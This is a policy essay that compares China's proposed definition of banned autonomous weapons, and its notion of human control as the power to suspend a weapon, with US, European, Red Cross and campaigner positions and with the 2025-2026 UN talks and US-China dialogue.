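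An ordinary anti-personnel mine has four of the traits. It can kill, nobody controls it after a soldier has buried it, many types have no off switch, and it explodes under anyone who steps on it. But a mine learns nothing, so it would pass. (Other treaties deal with mines.)

The most important condition for intelligent weapons is indiscriminate killing. Engineers put AI into a weapon largely so that it can tell targets apart, and almost any such weapon will attack some things and leave others alone. A drone that mistook one tractor in ten for a tank could kill many farmers, but it would not be killing regardless of target. A weapon that did kill regardless of target would usually already break the rule of distinction. The condition about evolution excludes most of the remaining weapons, because armies prefer to test software and then leave it unchanged, and few generals would buy a weapon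 that nobody could stop and that learned things its makers had not foreseen.

### Control as the power to stop

China says acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but must always be under human control. By China's explanation, this means that people can use them reliably and within the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and can suspend them at any time. It does not require a person to approve targets. The official position is therefore compatible with a human on the loop, such as an officer who watches two hundred drones and can switch them off.

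Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, reached the same conclusion in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the American military academy, West Point. Mako adds that a weapon could fall outside the ban and still be unable to recognise civilians reliably in a crowded place. China would answer that such a weapon breaks the law of war and is therefore also unacceptable. That answer is fair in principle, but each government would judge its own weapons. The First Additional Protocol requires China to review the legality of new weapons, and Mako notes that China, much like other major powers, reveals very little about how it does this.

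The two categories also leave a gap. A missile with fixed software that attacks only radars and takes no orders after launch would not be unacceptable, because it neither learns nor kills regardless of target, but it would not be acceptable either, because nobody could suspend it. China's paper contains no rule for such a weapon, and jamming could put many others in the same position. A swarm that loses its radio link is no longer under someone's control at all times, unless its designers have made it break off the attack when the link fails.

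China proposed that each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its "national situation". Under this proposal, one government could let an operator supervise no more than ten drones, while another could set no limit.

### Votes and talks in 2025 and 2026

China has kept to this position while the pressure for a treaty has grown. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered at the United Nations General Assembly in October, China supported a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". It said states should first agree on what the weapons are and how much to regulate. This order makes some sense, because states can't draft a ban without knowing what it covers. But it also suits any government that wants no treaty, because that government can dispute the definition for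 years.

On 6 November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted on a resolution calling for the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. According to the Lieber Institute, 156 states voted in favour. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained, as it had on the Assembly's first resolution about autonomous weapons in 2023. Later that month, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the weapons convention again called the convention the "most appropriate forum" and asked for a balance between legitimate security needs and humanitarian concerns. China has a veto in that forum but not in the General Assembly.

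The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It described lethal autonomous weapons and included requirements that humans exercise judgement and control and that people be able to understand what a weapon is likely to do. China therefore accepted more than its own five traits, but the wording left the legal form open. A few days later, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute and demanded treaty negotiations. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. China spoke for less than a minute. It welcomed the report and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", without committing itself to either side.

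The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the text at about two in the morning on the last night still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to these words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

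Neither Løvold nor JURIST names China among the states that weakened the text, but that is poor evidence that China wanted a stronger one. China had asked for delay, with definitions settled before any law. While Russia was objecting, China could get that delay without losing goodwill by using a veto.

### A Coruña and The Terminator

China has also become more reluctant to sign non-binding texts. In 2023 it endorsed a general call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. It did not endorse the more detailed document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 signed the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither China nor the United States signed.

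The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race. In the same readout, China's foreign ministry called military intelligentization a major trend that China would advance. The ministry gave no reason for refusing to sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the Party newspaper Beijing Daily, attributed the refusal partly to the usual objections to vague principles and Western dominance, but also wrote that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed to keep room to develop and deploy it. This is Jin's explanation, not the state's, but it is unusually frank for a Party newspaper and would account for the American refusal equally well.

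Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin used more dramatic language in the March 2026 remarks on human control. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he insisted on "human primacy" and warned that uncontrolled military AI could lead to a world like that of *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. He also repeated Li Song's 2021 objection to absolute military dominance.

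The remark sounds stricter than the 2022 paper because it covers all relevant weapons, not just the worst. But Jiang did not say what control requires, and in China's own paper it requires little more than the ability to stop a weapon. The proposed ban might not cover even the robot in the film. The robot kills many bystanders, but its makers sent it after one particular woman, so a lawyer could argue that it does not kill regardless of target.

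### What Yuan Yi asked for

In October 2019, Yuan Yi argued in PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper, that a major power should take the lead and promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. The government has asked countries for "self-restraint" in research but has never made such a promise itself, and in 2018 its diplomats said they did not want to ban development.

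Yuan's idea has a precedent in Chinese policy. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, without waiting for other countries to do the same. Other governments can partly check that promise, because a country that plans to strike first needs different forces from one that plans only to retaliate, but nobody could check a promise about the software in a drone. "Offensively" is also hard to define, since an army that fires at ships off its own coast will call this defence. Such a pledge would be most useful as a signal to China's own engineers and officers that their leaders did not want these weapons.

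Hong, another PLA author, demands that people keep the "right to fire", which is stricter than anything the government has proposed to the United Nations. The government's proposal would allow the software that PLA air defence officers described for assigning attacks, provided that somebody could switch it off.

### What outsiders have seen of the weapons

Most public evidence about China's autonomous weapons comes from parades, state television and sales brochures.

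| What outsiders saw | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft, submarines, ground vehicles and "robot wolves" in the Beijing parade, September 2025 | The PLA has built or bought them and wants others to know | Whether they work, and what they decide for themselves |
| A GJ-11 combat drone flying beside crewed fighters in an air force film, November 2025 | The drone can fly in formation | Who chooses its targets |
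| First flight of the Jiutian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones, December 2025 | The aircraft can fly | Whether it can launch a swarm under fire |
| One operator with more than 200 drones on state television, January 2026 | The PLA is testing supervision on this scale | Whether the operator would approve each attack |

The film and the television report are the most useful entries because they show machines in operation. But an air force chooses its best flight to film, and aircraft can fly in formation without software for recognising enemies.

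Published examples of China's ground systems point more to remote control and automatic driving than to machines that choose whom to kill. Chinese soldiers took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, but they steered it themselves. Reuters reported in 2025 that Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, had launched a military vehicle that used the Chinese AI model DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Hardly anyone wants to ban the kind of autonomy that lets a lorry drive itself to the front with ammunition.

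Ziyan, a Chinese company, advertised its Blowfish helicopter drones as able to carry out complex combat missions autonomously, including precision strikes. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of lethal attacks with full autonomy. Esper was describing advertisements, in which "autonomous" may mean only that the drone flies to coordinates that a person typed in. Sellers have an incentive to leave the meaning unclear. The Chinese drones that have killed the most people in other countries' wars, such as the Wing Loong II in Libya, are remotely piloted.

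Inspecting the machine does not help much either, because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack by itself in another, and the army can change the mode with a software update. An outsider would need test records, the orders given to operators, or the computer from a drone that had crashed in battle. China has published no such records or orders, and it has fought no recent war in which such a computer might have been recovered.

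The best candidate for an autonomous weapon in Chinese service is the ASN-301, which China paraded in 2017 and which closely resembles the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon it bought from Israel in the 1990s. If the ASN-301, like the Harpy, receives no commands after launch, it falls between China's two categories. It clearly does not meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon, but it is hard to see how people could suspend it at any time, as the definition of an acceptable one requires.

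No Chinese weapon that outsiders have seen breaks China's proposed ban, but this shows little, because a weapon would have to be designed with almost no regard for its user's own safety to break it. China's promise of constant human control is a better test, but there is too little public evidence to say whether its newer weapons would pass.

On 6 December 2026, the eve of the Zhuhai air show, the PLA Air Force invited representatives of more than 30 countries to a seminar on unmanned technology. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) reports that an official urged countries to coordinate their rules, and that the air force's displays at the show would include unmanned and intelligent equipment. Visitors cannot tell from the size and shape of this equipment what its software may do without human approval.

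### A shield or a first step?

Critics think that China wrote its definition to protect its own programmes. The wording would let China appear humane while giving up nothing. Critics can also point to the 2018 swarm contest, the abstentions and the warning in the 2022 paper that general prohibitions may undermine "legitimate defense capabilities". Mako calls the position comfortable and low-risk, and notes that China kept its demand for all five traits through the 2025 meetings.

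The first argument for the narrow ban China supports is that any ban agreed in this forum needs the consent of Russia and the United States, so it has to start small. A narrow ban would at least establish that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable. China itself cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but left armies free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. China joined the protocol even though Norinco was then offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could damage eyes, and production of the laser ended.

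The precedent is good evidence that China sometimes accepts limits on weapons it is already making. It also shows the weakness of the 2022 proposal, which would not stop any weapon that China or anyone else is known to sell. The critics therefore explain the current text better, but the defenders may still be right about where it could lead. China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution in 2022, and it accepted a general requirement of human judgement and control in September 2026.

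China could easily prove the critics wrong at the talks in 2027 and 2028. If it dropped indiscriminate killing and evolution from its criteria for a banned weapon, the ban would cover every lethal weapon that acts without human control and that nobody can stop, which might well include the ASN-301.

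## How do Chinese and Western positions differ?

Western governments and organisations have no common position on human control, and on several points the United States is closer to China than to Austria or the Red Cross. China's proposed ban looks evasive compared with the treaty that disarmament campaigners want, but not compared with American policy, which would ban only autonomous weapons that the law of war already forbids.

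### A divided West

American policy is based on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive was still in force in June 2026, when Qi Haotian of Peking University described it in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

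The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. American diplomats told other states in 2018 that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation, according to a Tsinghua University study by Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023), which draws on 21 interviews with delegates to the weapons talks. The Americans also long preferred the word "judgement" to "control". An officer who switches on a ship's automatic gun because missiles are coming has exercised judgement but does not control any of the shots.

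The United States wants voluntary rules. In March 2022 it drew up a list of good practices with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) reports that 54 other countries support a broader set of principles that the United States launched in 2023. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but against the 2025 resolution on which China abstained.

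Britain also favours voluntary rules. In 2022 its defence ministry asked for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, wording about as open to interpretation as the American version. France, Germany and five other European states went further that year, proposing to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. China proposed the same two tiers in 2022, but the European ban, unlike China's, would not require a weapon to kill indiscriminately or learn by itself.

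In 2021 the Red Cross recommended binding law that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that attack people. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be limited in the type of target and in the place, duration and scale of use, with a person who supervises and can step in.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty against autonomous weapons that target people, and against any that lack meaningful human control. Zhu Rongsheng and his co-authors report that in 2022 the campaign proposed that the treaty bind engineers and manufacturers as well as governments. They count the Red Cross as part of the campaign, but it is not a member. The campaign's closest allies among governments are mostly outside the West. By December 2022, a group of 13 states, including Argentina, Costa Rica,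 Nigeria and the Philippines, was demanding binding law.

Zhu Rongsheng and his co-authors attribute the split over a ban partly to differences in capability. States that cannot build intelligent weapons would lose little from a ban, while the United States and its allies have invested in them for decades. The same reasoning would explain Chinese caution, although the study places China in neither camp.

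| | Required human role | What it would ban | Binding or voluntary | Main reason for human control | Who can hold the military to its word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Power to suspend the weapon at any time | Weapons with all five traits | Binding law once states agree on definitions | Responsibility, ethics, avoiding an arms race | The Party's own bodies |
| United States | "Appropriate" judgement, often before launch | Nothing new | Voluntary | Obeying the law and the commander's intentions | Congress and the press |
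| Britain, France and Germany | Involvement suited to the context, or a responsible chain of command | Britain: nothing new. France and Germany: weapons completely outside human control | Britain: voluntary. France and Germany: a ban plus national rules | Law and accountability | Parliaments, courts, the International Criminal Court |
| Red Cross | Supervision, with limits on target, place and time | Unpredictable weapons and those that attack people | Binding | Protecting civilians, human dignity | States, under a new treaty |
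| Treaty campaigners | Meaningful control over each use of force | Weapons without such control and those that target people | Binding | Human dignity | States, under a new treaty |

The last column shows the sharpest contrast between China and the United States. Since December 2023 American law has required the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for putting limits in the annual defence bill, where the Pentagon would find them harder to undo.

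In China the Party controls the army, and no independent legislature or newspaper can demand an explanation. However, China joined the First Additional Protocol, which obliges it to review new weapons, while the United States never ratified the treaty and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. China's promise to review weapons therefore has a firmer legal basis, but more people are in a position to expose the United States if it breaks its own promise.

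### One weapon under three rules

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into the radar. Nobody approves the target, but an operator can call the drone back. It is like the Israeli Harpy with a recall signal added.

China's proposed ban would not cover the anti-radar drone, which has only one of the five traits that define a banned weapon. The drone can kill, since a radar may have a crew. But an operator can intervene and stop it, it attacks only radars, and its software does not change in flight. It is also "acceptable" in China's sense, provided that the radio link works and its user obeys the law of war.

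The American directive would class this drone as autonomous because it selects its own target after launch, even though an operator can recall it. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, but chiefly those that defend bases, ships and vehicles, whereas this drone searches for targets to attack. It would therefore need the review, and the Pentagon could then field it if tests showed that it would keep to the time and area its commander intended. If designers limited it to radars that an operator had already selected, it would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the review.

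The Red Cross would not ban the drone either, because it is aimed at equipment and because engineers can predict which signals will trigger an attack. But it would restrict how an army used the drone. It would probably accept half an hour above an air-defence battery in the desert, but it would not accept six hours above a city, because the enemy might switch on a radar beside a school.

All three rules permit the drone, but small changes to it separate them:

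| Version of the drone | China's proposal | American directive | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks radars, can be recalled | Acceptable | Permitted after review | Permitted within limits |
| Attacks radars, cannot be recalled | Not banned, but not acceptable | Permitted after review, if it ends its search as intended | Probably fails the demand for supervision |
| Attacks armed people, can be recalled | Not banned | Permitted after review, if it can obey the law | Banned |
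| Learns new targets in flight, can be recalled | Not banned | Permitted only if tests show it stays within the commander's intentions | Banned if its user cannot predict its attacks |

On the third version, which matters most for civilians, China and the United States take the same side against the Red Cross. China is stricter than the United States only about drones that nobody can recall.

### An American book in Chinese

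Many of the arguments in the Chinese debate came from abroad, some of them through *Army of None*, a book by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu Qichao, who directed a security institute at the National University of Defense Technology, and Long Kun, a master's student there, had translated the book with a colleague. They reviewed it in 2019 in an article called *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future War").

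Scharre had fought in Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, so Chinese readers were getting the case for human control from a man who had helped write American policy. He divides weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, which Zhu and Long call clear and concise. They also report his explanation of the accountability gap and his doubts that machines can tell fighters from civilians.

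Their summary includes a better argument about guilt than the one Wu and Qiao published in PLA Daily the following year. Wu and Qiao said the screen makes operators numb. In Scharre's version, even people who fire missiles from far away feel some guilt when they see the deaths they caused. The danger comes from handing the decision to a machine, because then nobody feels responsible enough to hold back. If that is right, human control is a sensible remedy.

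Zhu and Long also report a dispute over dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that an algorithm's decision to kill violates human dignity because no person has thought about it. Scharre replies that no law or tradition ever gave soldiers a right to a dignified death, and that being killed by a machine gun or a bomb isn't dignified. This is a strong reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely cruel, but a weaker one to Asaro, who objects to how the decision to kill is made rather than how the victim dies.

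Some passages in the review resemble later articles in PLA Daily. Zhu and Long cite a 2009 US Air Force plan and write that the American military hopes to shorten the decision cycle to microseconds or even nanoseconds. Li Shihua and two co-authors made the same forecast in 2021. In 2020, Xu and Yang made a point close to Scharre's, that AI is mostly software, which people can copy for free and send across borders instantly. These similarities don't prove that the later writers borrowed from the review, since they could all have read the American sources themselves.

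The reviewers complain that Scharre calls Syria and Iraq rogue states, uses the Japanese name for islands that China claims, and describes China as heading towards a surveillance dystopia. They also find his four proposals for arms control too brief, but they do not dispute his case for keeping people in charge.

### What is left that is Chinese?

The Chinese debate would contain much less without the ideas of the human in the loop, the accountability gap and the law of war, and some of the rest has Western parallels. The Maoist belief that people decide wars has Chinese wording but resembles the American special forces motto that humans are more important than hardware. According to Geopolitechs, China's delegates at the A Coruña summit promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", a phrase that a Western defence ministry could also have used.

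One real difference is that the Party controls the Chinese military. Western generals also answer to politicians, but those politicians can lose elections, and the generals' loyalty is not to their party. The arguments also have different targets. Chinese diplomats tie human control to complaints about American dominance and insist that AI safety must not become an excuse for technological barriers, while Western campaigners who want to restrain autonomous weapons are usually criticising their own governments as well.

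The two debates also treat the individual soldier differently. Zhu and Long retell the philosopher Michael Walzer's "naked soldier" stories, in which a soldier has an enemy in his sights, sees a defenceless human being and does not fire. Western critics of autonomous weapons count such mercy among the main things a machine would remove. This mercy is hard to reconcile with a military ethics that starts from obedience to the Party, which may be why PLA authors write more about the commander's authority than about the soldier's conscience.

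### Two glossaries

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's security centre have run an unofficial dialogue on military AI, with 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams found they needed to define their terms, and decided to write parallel glossaries instead of a joint one. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary and added terms in 2025 and 2026. None of the definitions is official.

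The American experts define "meaningful human control" in three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the attack is lawful. The weapon has passed tests and its operators have been trained, so that their control is effective. This definition comes from a paper by Horowitz and Scharre, so Scharre's ideas have shaped both sides of the discussion.

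Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) claims that the Americans lack the concept of human control, while the Chinese have begun to make it more concrete. The American glossary does include the concept, but the Pentagon's directive refers to judgement instead. The Tsinghua experts' definition of intelligent weapons calls for people to keep the necessary ability to intervene, and the Chinese government's 2022 paper calls for them to be able to suspend a weapon. The American experts emphasise what a person knows before attacking, while the Chinese texts focus on the ability to act afterwards.

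The same difference also appears in the Brookings entry on "chain of decision", which lists six steps, from identifying a target to terminating and resetting the task. The four definitions that follow all concern finding and checking targets. The entry does not define termination, which is central to the Chinese idea of control.

The dialogue produced another pair of papers in September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wanted to ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems by itself and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents.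 Jiang also asked for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Chinese officials also might not answer the hotline in a crisis, as they refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. Qi's more modest suggestion might work better. He would use the channel only to establish whether an incident is real, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later.

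### What the leaders have agreed

Governments have put less in writing than the experts have. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have made similar statements, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) treats the 2024 understanding as proof that rivals who distrust each other can still agree on something essential. Biden and Xi could also agree easily, because neither wanted a machine to make that decision.

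Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. After they met in Washington in September, the two governments described the outcome differently. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese account, which included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and are not arms control.

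The most ambitious agreement is also the least documented. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement rests on his spoken account and appears in no written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

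Even if Bessent meant what he said, he promised little. He said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which leaves out smaller ones, such as a single drone strike. A person "involved" in an AI's decision may only have seen it. If a president ordered an invasion and machines chose every target, a human would still have been involved in launching the operation.

### Do they nearly agree?

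There is a good case that Chinese and Western positions are similar. The Chinese and US governments both accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people must keep some form of control. Both would let a supervised weapon choose its own targets, and both resist the broad ban that campaigners want. Qi writes that their positions are "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who heads the United Nations' disarmament research institute, told an audience in Beijing that countries broadly agree on the core principles.

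China and the United States also act alike. Both declined to sign the A Coruña declaration, as did Russia and Israel (CIGI, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). The Pentagon is setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), while the PLA tests how many drones one operator can supervise. On this view, both countries care most about keeping the freedom to build such weapons.

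One argument that the positions differ is that each side means something different by control. For example, an officer who can switch off a swarm but knows nothing about its targets has the power to stop that China's paper describes, but cannot make the informed decision that the American experts require. An officer who studies an area for a day and then launches a missile that nobody can recall has exercised judgement in the American sense, but the missile is not under human control in the Chinese sense.

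The principle that AI should stay out of nuclear command and control is not fully settled. Geiss listed it among the points of broad agreement, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the Xiao and colleagues collection, calls a complete ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for narrower red lines.

The first case better describes which weapons the two governments would allow, but the second matters more in a crisis. If an American and a Chinese drone ship collided, each government might say its vessel had been under human control. The American government could mean that a commander had approved the mission, and the Chinese government that an operator could have stopped it. Both statements could be true even if nobody was watching when the ships collided.
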